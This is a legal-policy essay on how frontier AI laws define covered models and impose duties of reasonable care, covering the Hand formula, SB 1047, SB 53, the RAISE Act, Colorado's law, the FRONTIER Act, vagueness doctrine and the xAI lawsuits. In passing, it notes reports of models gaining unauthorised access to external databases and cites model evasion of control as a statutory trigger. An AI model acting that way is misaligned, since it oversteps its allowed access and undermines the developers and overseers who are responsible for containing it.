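A regulator with more freedom would still face limits from the courts. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, the forty-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Under the major questions doctrine, they also expect Congress to have clearly authorized any agency decision of great economic or political importance. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lists both among the obstacles to updating a definition quickly.

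These limits matter most where Congress uses a vague term and expects an agency to define it. Suppose a statute covered "frontier models" without defining them, and Commerce read the term to mean any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A developer whose model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train could argue that the term means only the few best models of the day, and a court would not have to accept Commerce's view. If the statute instead let Commerce set the number, the court would mainly ask whether Commerce had stayed within that power, followed the right procedure and given sensible reasons.

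An express power to adjust a number is therefore fairly safe in court. The AI Incident Reporting Act's power is also express, but much broader. If a Secretary used it to designate thousands of small developers, they might invoke the major questions doctrine, though a duty that consists only of reporting is an unlikely candidate for a major question. A definition that Congress writes itself avoids these challenges, at the price of being much harder to change. (The federal doctrines would not bind a California agency, which answers to the state's own administrative law.)

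Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a capability-based "dynamic definition" in consultation with the private sector and update it regularly. This would track dangerous models better than a fixed number does. But it would need explicit wording in the statute to withstand a court challenge, and the consultations would give the companies with the most expertise a regular chance to influence who the law covers.

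A simpler fix is to let the regulator raise or lower the number within limits set by Congress. For example, the statute could start at 10^26 and allow Commerce to choose any figure between 10^25 and 10^27 after a yearly review. A start-up at 10^24 would still know that Commerce could not lower the number enough to cover it, and a judge would have a clear limit to enforce. This range would not cover small specialised models, which need a separate trigger.

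Flexibility matters more if Congress also overrides state law, as both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would. Hashim quotes Nat Purser of the research institute AVERI, who thinks a federal regime that displaces state safety laws should at least be able to evolve. At present, if the federal government did nothing about a dangerous model at 5 × 10^25 operations, California could lower its own threshold. The House bill would probably prevent California from doing so, and since the Under Secretary could not lower the federal threshold either, Congress would have to act.

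## What does a duty of reasonable care ask of a frontier developer?

Several US bills have included a duty of reasonable care for AI developers, which already applies to drivers, surgeons and ladder makers. The duty comes from negligence, a branch of tort law (the law on compensating people for wrongful harm). Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have and so caused their injury. A company can therefore cause a disaster without being negligent if no sensible precaution would have prevented it.

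### How courts decide what is reasonable

Courts often begin with custom, meaning what others in the same business do. If most operators take a precaution, it is evidently affordable. But custom isn't decisive. In 1928 two tugs without working radios missed the weather warnings and lost their coal barges in a storm off the US east coast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932) Judge Learned Hand still held the owner responsible, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible device.

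Expert witnesses tell the court what is customary and what else was possible. American courts usually, but not always, let the medical profession set its own standard. An exception was *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which Washington's supreme court found two eye doctors negligent for not giving a young patient a simple glaucoma test, even though their profession did not routinely test people under 40, of whom only about one in 25,000 had the disease. Courts also treat published technical standards as evidence. A company that followed a respected standard has a good defence, though a court can still find the standard inadequate.

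Courts can also weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. A defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the burden of taking it, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss from the accident. Hand did not expect judges to fill in the numbers, and two years later he wrote that only the burden of care could ever be estimated, and often not even that. Judges usually instruct juries on the reasonable person standard rather than the formula.

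Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and would help prevent a $1 billion loss. The cost is 2% of the loss, so reasonable care requires the safeguard if it lowers the probability of the loss by more than 2 percentage points. Experts might estimate that reduction at anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percentage points.

| Chance of the loss that the safeguard removes | Expected loss avoided | Does reasonable care require it? |
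|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 million | No |
| 1% | $10 million | No |
| 5% | $50 million | Yes |
| 10% | $100 million | Yes |

Whether reasonable care requires the safeguard depends on whose estimate the court accepts. Averaging the estimates doesn't help much, because the result depends on the kind of average. The ordinary average of 0.1% and 10% is about 5%, which makes the safeguard compulsory, but the geometric mean, which forecasters often prefer when estimates differ by large factors, is 1%, which makes it optional. A judge can exclude an expert whose methods are unreliable, but several methods may be defensible because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count.

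The experts' disagreement matters less as the potential harm grows. If the loss would be $100 billion, the safeguard is worth buying for any reduction above 0.02%, and even the most sceptical expert estimates 0.1%. Experts would still disagree about expensive precautions, such as delaying a release for six months. The burden can also be hard to estimate, since a filter that blocks questions about weapons also blocks some questions from biology students.

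### Reasonable care in three states

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, came closest to applying this kind of duty to frontier models. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would have required developers to assess their models' risks and adopt reasonable safeguards before release. It would also have banned the release or use of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

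Earlier versions required a developer to give "reasonable assurance" that its model would not pose such a risk. In August 2024, after Anthropic and others asked for changes, legislators replaced this with "reasonable care". Assurance depends on how strong the evidence about the model is, while care depends on how the developer behaved. For example, Anthropic could neither confirm nor rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's biological weapons threshold. It might have struggled to give assurance about the model, but it would have had a much stronger case that it had taken care, because it had run the tests and added safeguards.

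The final bill listed four considerations for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety protocol
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks

The comparison with rivals made industry custom relevant. But under the bill none of the four considerations was conclusive, so a court could still have decided, as Hand did about the tugs, that the whole industry's practice fell short. Like the EU's criteria for designating models, the list assigned no weights to the considerations. Developers would have had a clearer idea of which records to keep than of when they had done enough.

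The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The ban applied to the risk itself and not the developer's conduct, so under a literal reading, a developer that tested its model diligently but reached the wrong conclusion could have broken the law. The March 2026 amendments that aligned the Act with California's SB 53 removed the ban.

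Colorado's 2024 AI Act applied reasonable care to a different harm, discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. If a developer took the steps the Act listed, such as giving its customers documentation about a system's risks, the law presumed that it had used reasonable care unless the state's attorney general proved otherwise. Businesses still objected, and legislators postponed the Act, then replaced it in 2026 before its duties took effect. The new law dropped the general duty and focuses on notices and explanations for people affected by automated decisions.

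None of these three duties ever reached a court, so they provide no evidence about how judges would apply one to an AI developer. They show that such duties are hard to enact and keep. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, finds that the most pro-regulatory state proposals failed to gain support, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

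### The FRONTIER Act's balance of benefits and risks

The main safety test in the FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, is whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill does not use the words "reasonable care" for this test. It defines acceptable mitigation as enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

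This resembles Hand's formula, but Hand's formula weighs the cost of each precaution against the harm it would prevent, while the House definition weighs all of a model's benefits against all of its remaining risk. Suppose a model will bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $10 billion. The benefits are five times the expected loss, so the model passes. Now suppose a $20 million safeguard would halve the risk. It would avoid an expected loss of $5 billion, 250 times its cost, so leaving it out would be plainly negligent under Hand's formula. The House definition doesn't require the safeguard, because the model passes without it.

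The definition works better for deciding whether to release a model at all. If the same model would bring only $5 billion in benefits and nobody could make it safer, the model would fail. A court using Hand's formula could reach the same result by treating withholding the model as a precaution that costs $5 billion and avoids a $10 billion loss. Congress could cover both situations by also requiring any safeguard that costs much less than the harm it would prevent.

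The bill does not specify whose estimate of the anticipated benefits counts. A developer that sincerely expects its model to cure major diseases could justify a great deal of risk, and most of the people bearing that risk would have had no say. The licensed evaluators who assess very large developers would presumably have to judge the benefits themselves, which is an unusual task for safety engineers.

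The bill also attaches few direct consequences to missing the test, which mainly defines what evaluators measure. If an evaluator finds a deficiency and recommends a correction, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The evaluator then has a week to give an opinion on whether that is adequate, and the opinion goes to the Under Secretary of Commerce. A very large developer faces penalties of up to $1 million a day if it refuses the evaluator access, fails to file a report or misrepresents the facts in one, but the penalty clause does not list falling short of acceptable mitigation. The Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrections mandatory, and the Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

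This wording could still change. Targeted News Service reported that Representative Trahan released a summary of an updated bill on 19 November, with the full text to follow.

### Duties of care in the Senate

Senators have discussed a more direct duty. On 11 September, Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Three days later, Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable steps and send government auditors to test products.

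A duty to design with a goal in mind would be easy to satisfy, since every leading developer already professes that goal. A duty to prove that a company had taken reasonable steps would be much stronger. It would put the burden of producing evidence on the company, which has most of it, and the secretary could act before anyone was hurt. But Reuters could not find out what would count as reasonable. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of September. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said any committee vote on the bill would have to wait until after the November election.

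Other federal proposals would impose a duty of care on chatbot developers. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn would require them to "exercise reasonable care" to prevent and mitigate "reasonably foreseeable" harms to users, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes what appears to be the same bill and says it would also let injured people sue AI developers under strict liability, where a company can owe compensation even if it was careful. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that a House Democrat proposed in October to make it easier to sue AI developers for damages. Nonnecke's *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* (2026) argues that without a duty of care, parents will have to anticipate every new way a chatbot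 can harm their children.

A duty of reasonable care works better for harms that chatbots cause to individuals than for catastrophes. Chatbots have many millions of users, so such harms will recur, and courts can work out case by case which precautions a developer should have taken. Catastrophes will hopefully be so rare that courts will have almost no cases to learn from.

### Rules that a company writes for itself

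SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, but the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the framework's contents, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis of the July 2025 version. Under that version, a developer that decided to deploy a model despite a catastrophic risk would have had to publish its reasons. SB 1047 would instead have banned the release if the risk was unreasonable.

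The veto was one reason for the change. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) describes SB 53 as a compromise that avoided "prescriptive mandates", and notes that some prominent opponents of SB 1047 praised it. The other reason was uncertainty about what to require. If legislators act on thin evidence, they may entrench useless precautions, but if they wait, a disaster may come first. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains that the law is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. It relies on companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims.

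The result is a rule in Kaplow's sense, since its content is settled before anyone acts, but an unusual one because the company settles it. If a developer promises outside testers 30 days with every model before release and then gives them 20, the attorney general can prove a violation with little more than the testing dates. A developer that promises to arrange outside testing "where appropriate" could give testers two days, or none, and probably still be following its framework.

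A law of this kind therefore penalises precise promises more than vague ones. Anthropic replaced many of its pre-set conditions with overall judgment in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect. The company gave other reasons, and nothing shows that the law played a part, but firm promises had become riskier. A developer can also change its promises, though the California law requires it to publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore loosen its framework, release a model the next day and publish the change and its justification weeks later.

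Publicity limits this to some extent. Journalists, customers and rivals can compare frameworks, and a company that visibly weakens its own may lose business or staff. But a coalition including Common Sense Media and Consumer Reports did not think this was enough. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its co-signatories asked for mandatory government safety standards, arguing that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". They also wanted independent audits.

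The FRONTIER Act partly meets that objection. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. A yearly audit would check only whether large developers had followed their own frameworks. For very large developers, licensed evaluators would also judge whether the frameworks were adequate. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill, compares the audit to a professor quickly checking that a student has answered the question, and the evaluation to the slower job of judging whether the argument is sound. He thinks reserving evaluations for the biggest companies is efficient, and warns that technical standards written into the statute would go out of date.

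This is a sensible way to save effort, but it lets developers in the middle tier largely write their own rules. A developer that had spent $9 billion on AI over three years would be in that tier, and it would pass its audit if it followed its own framework, even a weak one. The public's protection would depend on the Under Secretary's minimum requirements, which nobody has written yet.

Some legislators still appeal to care. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly states that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The phrase is in a statement of intent, so it creates no duty that an official could enforce, but an injured person's lawyer might quote it in court.

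A developer's published framework could also become evidence in a negligence case. Many American courts let a jury hear that a company broke its own policy but do not treat the breach as negligence in itself, partly to avoid punishing companies that set themselves high standards. The framework would show which dangers the developer had foreseen and which precautions it had thought practical, and both would help a plaintiff.

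### Would a general duty add anything?

Supporters of a general duty argue that it keeps up with the technology without new legislation. For example, Ziosi notes that models have gained unauthorised access to external databases. Once developers know this can happen, a reasonable developer isolates its models more carefully during testing, and a court can expect that without waiting for the law to be amended. A company's own framework, by contrast, changes only when the company chooses to change it.

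They also point out that negligence law already applies to AI developers unless a statute displaces it. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to proceed with negligence and other claims against Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbot. On this view, a statutory duty would add little to what developers already owe.

This argument is weaker than it seems for catastrophes. Unless a terrorist's attack was foreseeable, a court might find that the terrorist's deliberate crime, not the developer's carelessness, was its legal cause. A statute can settle that point and let an official enforce the duty before anyone is injured. Because these provisions add to the common-law duty, a developer that accepts that duty still has some reason to resist the statute.

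Opponents worry that after a disaster, a precaution nobody had thought necessary can look obvious. Kamin and Rachlinski tested this in 1995, in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, by asking people about a city's precaution against a flood. About three-quarters of those who judged beforehand thought a flood too unlikely to justify the precaution. Most of those who were told that the flood had happened found the city negligent for not taking it. Attempts to correct this hindsight bias made no significant difference. An AI developer could expect similar treatment, though it could protect itself somewhat by recording its estimates and reasons before release.

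A court's ruling is harder to predict because the industry has no settled custom. The leading companies' safety policies differ and keep changing, so a court could not easily determine what a typical careful developer does. A custom may yet form. CSIS finds that four measures for frontier developers recur in American and foreign legislation, and a practice that several laws require soon becomes customary. Whether the remaining uncertainty would make a duty unconstitutionally vague is a separate question.

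Courts will probably not clarify the duty quickly. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle the Florida case in January 2026, before a trial could establish what reasonable care required of them. Catastrophes are likely to be much rarer than individual injuries, and victims might struggle to trace one to a particular model.

The threat of a lawsuit also weakens when the harm exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose a $2 billion safeguard would remove a 1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. It would avoid an expected loss of $10 billion, so reasonable care requires it. But if the company has only $100 billion to lose, leaving the safeguard out adds $1 billion to its expected liability, so it would save $1 billion on average by being negligent.

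Enforcement before any harm occurs, as the Senate negotiators discussed, would address this problem because the company would have to act while it could still afford to. It would also avoid judging the company in hindsight. But the official would have no accident to cite as evidence, and would have to persuade a court using the same disputed probabilities, which experts may put anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

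## Are open-ended AI safety duties too vague to be law?

Critics who call an AI safety duty "too vague" may mean that it is unconstitutional or that it will work badly in practice. The constitutional claim is that a court should strike the law down because people can't tell what it forbids or because officials can enforce it as they please. This claim seldom succeeds against laws that regulate business. The practical claim is stronger: even a valid law will do damage if developers can't tell what it requires, because they will drop harmless projects and those with the best lawyers will cope best.

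### What makes a law void in the United States

The US Constitution guarantees due process, which courts interpret as requiring fair notice of what a law forbids. Fair notice is less than certainty. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), executives in the turpentine trade faced criminal charges under the main US antitrust law, which by then banned only unreasonable restraints of trade. They argued that they could not know in advance what a jury would find unreasonable. Justice Holmes replied that the law is full of cases where "a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly" some matter of degree. (The Supreme Court reversed the convictions anyway, because of a fault in the jury instructions.)

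In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that made it a crime for state contractors to pay less than the "current rate" of wages in the locality. Employers in the same area paid different rates, and nobody could tell where a locality ended, so contractors had to guess. The Court distinguished this law from those whose words have a settled meaning in the common law, even if people might disagree about degree. Oklahoma's law failed because it depended on a figure that the legislature had never fixed. A compute threshold that leaves open whether failed training runs count has a mild form of the same defect.

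*Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) explains how strictly courts should judge vagueness in different kinds of law. An Illinois village required shops to get a licence before selling items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs, and a shop that sold pipes and rolling papers challenged the ordinance before anyone had enforced it. The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance, reasoning that economic regulation can be less precise because businesses can study a law before they act and ask officials what it means. Courts also tolerate more vagueness when the penalties are civil or the government has to prove that the defendant acted knowingly, but much less when a law may restrict speech.

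Critics of risk-based AI laws have a better precedent in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). A federal statute imposed at least 15 years in prison on people caught with a gun after three violent felonies, and it counted any felony that involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the ordinary case of the crime, such as a typical attempted burglary, and estimate how dangerous it was, without considering what the defendant had actually done. After trying several times to give the clause a stable meaning, the Court struck it down because nobody could say which version of a crime was the ordinary one or how much risk was enough.

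In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the Court struck down a similar clause in immigration law. Deportation is a civil matter, but four of the five justices in the majority thought its consequences were severe enough to justify the stricter test. A company facing the forced shutdown of its main product could try the same argument.

Justice Scalia, who wrote the opinion in *Johnson*, objected to estimating the risk of an imaginary crime. He did not doubt the validity of laws that apply a phrase such as "substantial risk" to what somebody really did.

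### Which AI duties are most exposed?

"Reasonable care" is the phrase in recent AI bills least open to a vagueness challenge, because it has a settled common-law meaning, which *Connally* distinguished from vague language. American states have long prosecuted careless drivers, even those who hit no one, and courts have mostly accepted this. Frontier AI has no settled custom, so some cases are hard to predict, but under *Nash*, hard cases don't make a law void.

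"Unreasonable risk" is more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge, at least in a law that bans the release of any model that poses one. As in *Johnson*, someone has to estimate a risk and then decide how much is too much. The resemblance is only partial, because an official would judge a real model with its test results and safeguards. But before release, much of the estimate is a prediction about unknown people, including who will download the model, what they will try to do with it and whether anyone will stop them.

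A phrase like "unreasonable risk" does not by itself make a duty too vague to be law. US manufacturers must already tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about products that create an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, and they face civil penalties for knowingly failing to do so. But a toaster maker can usually judge that risk from past fires, while an AI developer may have no comparable record.

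The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before the U.S. House of Representatives, makes "imminent catastrophic risk" the trigger for emergency orders. It defines part of that phrase in detail. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model helps with a weapon, evades control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The bill excludes information already publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than an AI model. But it requires only a "foreseeable and material" risk, with no minimum probability, and defines "imminent" as "present or impending". A risk can be present today even if the disaster is ten years away, so the definition may remove much of the ordinary meaning of "imminent".

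This loose wording is still unlikely to surprise a developer, because the order to suspend a model gives notice. The wording does risk arbitrary enforcement, but a court would probably address that by reviewing individual orders, as far as the bill allows, rather than strike down the clause.

A ban on releasing a model that poses an "unreasonable risk" is therefore the most vulnerable of the three to a vagueness challenge, especially if a developer can be penalized when it was not careless and received no warning. New York's RAISE Act contained such a ban until the March 2026 amendments. Even that ban would probably have survived a challenge to the whole law, because its penalties were civil and it applied only to large companies. A developer that had tested its model diligently would have had a better chance of defeating a particular penalty.

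An intent requirement would make such a ban much safer from a vagueness challenge. If the law penalised only developers that knew of a serious risk and released the model anyway, a defendant could hardly claim it had no warning. But a developer could then avoid liability by not looking for dangers, so the law would also need a duty to test.

Criminal penalties have the opposite effect. Early versions of California's SB 1047 required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Legislators removed the perjury penalty in August 2024.

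Whether a duty is too vague could depend most on whether building a model counts as speech. In its complaint against Colorado's AI law, xAI (2026), which makes the chatbot Grok, argues that each of its choices in developing Grok is "an expressive act". It adds that any way of taking reasonable care against discrimination would require changing the training data, the model or its fine-tuning. A court that agreed that these choices are speech would require the law to be worded much more precisely.

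Duties about catastrophic risk are less vulnerable to this argument because some of them, such as protecting a model from theft or isolating it during tests, don't affect its answers, though training it to refuse questions about weapons does. In the Florida case over a teenager's death, the judge was not prepared to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output is speech.

### The campaign against SB 1047 and later bills

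Opponents of SB 1047 mostly objected on practical grounds. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, wrote that it was "practically impossible" for the builder of a large model to ensure that nobody would use it to cause serious harm. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that developers cannot predict every possible use of their models. Both were objecting to something close to a guarantee of safety. That was a reasonable worry about the bill's earlier "reasonable assurance" wording, but a duty of care requires only sensible precautions against foreseeable dangers. Jaikumar Ramaswamy, the chief legal officer of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, objected to the bill's numerical thresholds, which he called "arbitrary and shifting".

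Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, answered that centuries of common law had defined reasonable care. In a 2024 RAND report, Ketan Ramakrishnan and two co-authors concluded that AI developers already face considerable liability under ordinary tort law, particularly if they neglect rigorous safety practices. If so, a statutory duty adds little new uncertainty. This reply works well against the constitutional claim but less well against the practical one, because they also found that nobody can be sure how courts will apply tort law to AI. That uncertainty may already be hurting developers, and an official who can seek penalties before any harm occurs could add to it.

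The burden of an open-ended duty on small companies depends mainly on what triggers it. If the duty cost $2 million a year in legal advice, that would be 0.4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, the threshold for the strictest duties in California's SB 53, but 40% for a start-up earning $5 million. The start-up would pay nothing if a numeric trigger excluded it, whereas a vague trigger might force it to buy the advice anyway.

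A numeric trigger does not protect small companies from a law's indirect effects. Many build on models that larger developers release openly. If a large developer can't predict whether officials will blame it for what others do with its model, it may withhold the weights. The small companies would then lose a free model because of a law that doesn't cover them. This seems to be the most serious form of the practical objection, though the law is also meant to make developers withhold the weights of a truly dangerous model.

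Critics also called Colorado's 2024 AI Act too vague. *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), a summary of the replacement law by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, lists the duty of reasonable care among the "vague standards" that legislators removed. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, counts the same duty among the important safety requirements that the state lost.

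Critics also object to detailed rules. The American Enterprise Institute, for example, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track". Anyone who rejects precise rules as too rigid and general duties as too vague is left with disclosure laws. But these laws compel companies to speak, which raises First Amendment problems that a duty to act carefully may avoid.

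### What courts have decided so far

The clearest ruling on vagueness in an AI law concerns a disclosure law, California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, including twelve listed topics. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law took its trade secrets, compelled it to speak and was too vague. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement while the case continued.

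The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of Judge Bernal's reasoning. xAI objected that the law did not define "dataset" or "data point", and Bernal observed that the company used "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint. xAI also objected that the law's list of topics was not exhaustive. Bernal answered that the Ninth Circuit, the region's appeals court, had accepted laws with no list of factors, so an incomplete list was probably enough.

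xAI had asked the court to find the law's provisions vague on their face. Bernal treated the claim as a challenge to how the law applied to xAI, and he would not rule on problems that the company had not shown it faced. He also left open the possibility of a different result once both sides had produced more evidence.

His reasoning would help defend a duty of care. SB 1047's list of four considerations was also incomplete. A developer whose published safety policy refers to "catastrophic" risk and "significant" help would find it awkward to tell a judge that such words have no usable meaning.

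xAI did better on speech. Bernal applied the intermediate test for laws on commercial speech and found a "distinct possibility" that the company would eventually win, though not a likelihood. The Knight First Amendment Institute has urged the Ninth Circuit to apply a more relaxed test to laws that give customers accurate information. On 18 November xAI asked that court to reverse Bernal's decision. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the court had not published a decision ten days later.

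The other suit did challenge a duty of care. In its April 2026 complaint against Colorado's attorney general, xAI objected that the state's AI Act left "reasonable care" and "reasonably foreseeable" undefined. It also asked how many consumer reports would make an allegation of discrimination "credible". The company argued that, because only the attorney general could enforce the Act, an official could use its vague terms against political opponents. It also criticised the attorney general's power to write rules under the Act. Rules could have answered many of xAI's questions, but the Act did not require the attorney general to write any.

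The federal Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, but on equal protection grounds, objecting to how the Act defined discrimination. On 27 April a magistrate judge stayed enforcement. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, the state's attorney general had joined the request because legislators might soon replace the Act. The legislature replaced it in May.

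No judge had ruled on the vagueness claim by then. LexBlog thinks the substance of the rewrite came mainly from business pressure and the governor's working group, and that the lawsuit affected its speed. Gibson's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) reports that the case was still open on 1 June. In *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*, McDermott expects xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law too.

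As of early December 2026, there appears to be no lawsuit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. SB 53 would be hard to challenge as vague, because it mainly requires developers to follow frameworks they wrote themselves. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad First Amendment ruling in xAI's California case could affect all three laws.

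### Legal certainty in the EU

EU courts apply a principle called legal certainty, which requires a law to be clear and predictable enough for people to know their obligations, especially where breaking it could cost them money. The principle resembles the American requirement of fair notice, and courts rarely use either one to strike down a law for its general wording.

In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager convicted of unlawfully selling medicinal products, including vitamin C, argued that the definition of a medicinal product was too vague. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed, holding that a law can be foreseeable even if people need legal advice to understand it, and that professionals can be expected to take special care in judging the risks of their work. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in *Rosneft* (2017), when a Russian oil company complained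 that sanctions with criminal penalties used undefined terms. It held that judges may clarify general terms gradually, as long as the result is reasonably foreseeable.

The AI Act's duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks would probably pass this test, because it applies to well-advised companies that employ specialists in those risks. A provider that assessed nothing could not claim surprise, but one fined for omitting a safety evaluation that nobody had yet proposed would have a better case. A court could cancel or reduce that fine without annulling the duty.

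The EU has also tried to clarify the duty through a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which providers can follow to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign it, and Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, said that the code introduced "a number of legal uncertainties" and went far beyond the Act. Companies can thus criticise a general duty as too vague and later object to the detail meant to clarify it, perhaps sincerely in both cases.

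### What would make these duties clearer?

Legislators can reduce the uncertainty of an open-ended duty in several ways, and most of them bring back some weakness of a bright line.

| Cure | When the developer learns what is enough | What it brings back |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe harbour** | Before acting, if it follows the list | Developers can satisfy the list and miss its purpose |
| **Guidance** | Before acting, but officials may depart from it | Advice that goes out of date |
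| **Advance ruling** | Before acting, for one plan | Companies can find out exactly how far they may go |
| **Rulemaking** | When the regulator publishes the rule | Lobbying over the wording and the cost of revising it |
| **Notice and cure** | After a violation but before any penalty | Little, but the first violation is free |

A safe harbour gives the most certainty to a developer that uses it, provided the steps it requires are specific. A list that requires "appropriate testing" just restates the duty. A specific list can shield a developer from liability for dangers that its drafters never considered, so the regulator needs to be able to revise it quickly.

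Guidance is easier to issue than binding rules, but it is also easier to change, which makes it less reliable. It protects companies best where courts hold officials to it. EU courts require the Commission to give good reasons for departing from its own guidelines, and the judge who cancelled MetLife's designation took a similar view of US financial regulators.

Antitrust law has used advance rulings for decades. The standard in *Nash* is still uncertain in borderline cases, but a company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the government intends to challenge it. An AI developer could similarly ask a regulator about a proposed set of safeguards. The ruling would cover only the model and safeguards the developer described, and an agency with few evaluators might take months to issue it. Still, advance rulings may be more practical for AI than for most industries because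 there are only a few leading developers.

Rulemaking comes closest to a bright line because it settles part of the duty before anyone has to comply. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days from enactment to take public comment and set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The duty to publish a framework would begin no earlier than a year after enactment, so developers would have about six months to adapt if the Under Secretary met the deadline. The bill does not postpone the developers' deadline if the regulations are late, so they might have to write their frameworks without knowing the minimum requirements. Colorado's replacement law requires the attorney general to finish the rules by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect.

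That law also gives companies 60 days to fix an alleged violation before the attorney general can sue, though this provision expires after three years. A period like this almost completely resolves the complaint about fair notice and leaves the standard as flexible as before. It works for missing documents, weak testing procedures and other faults that a company can correct. It would be useless against the release of a dangerous model's weights, because people could copy them on the first day.
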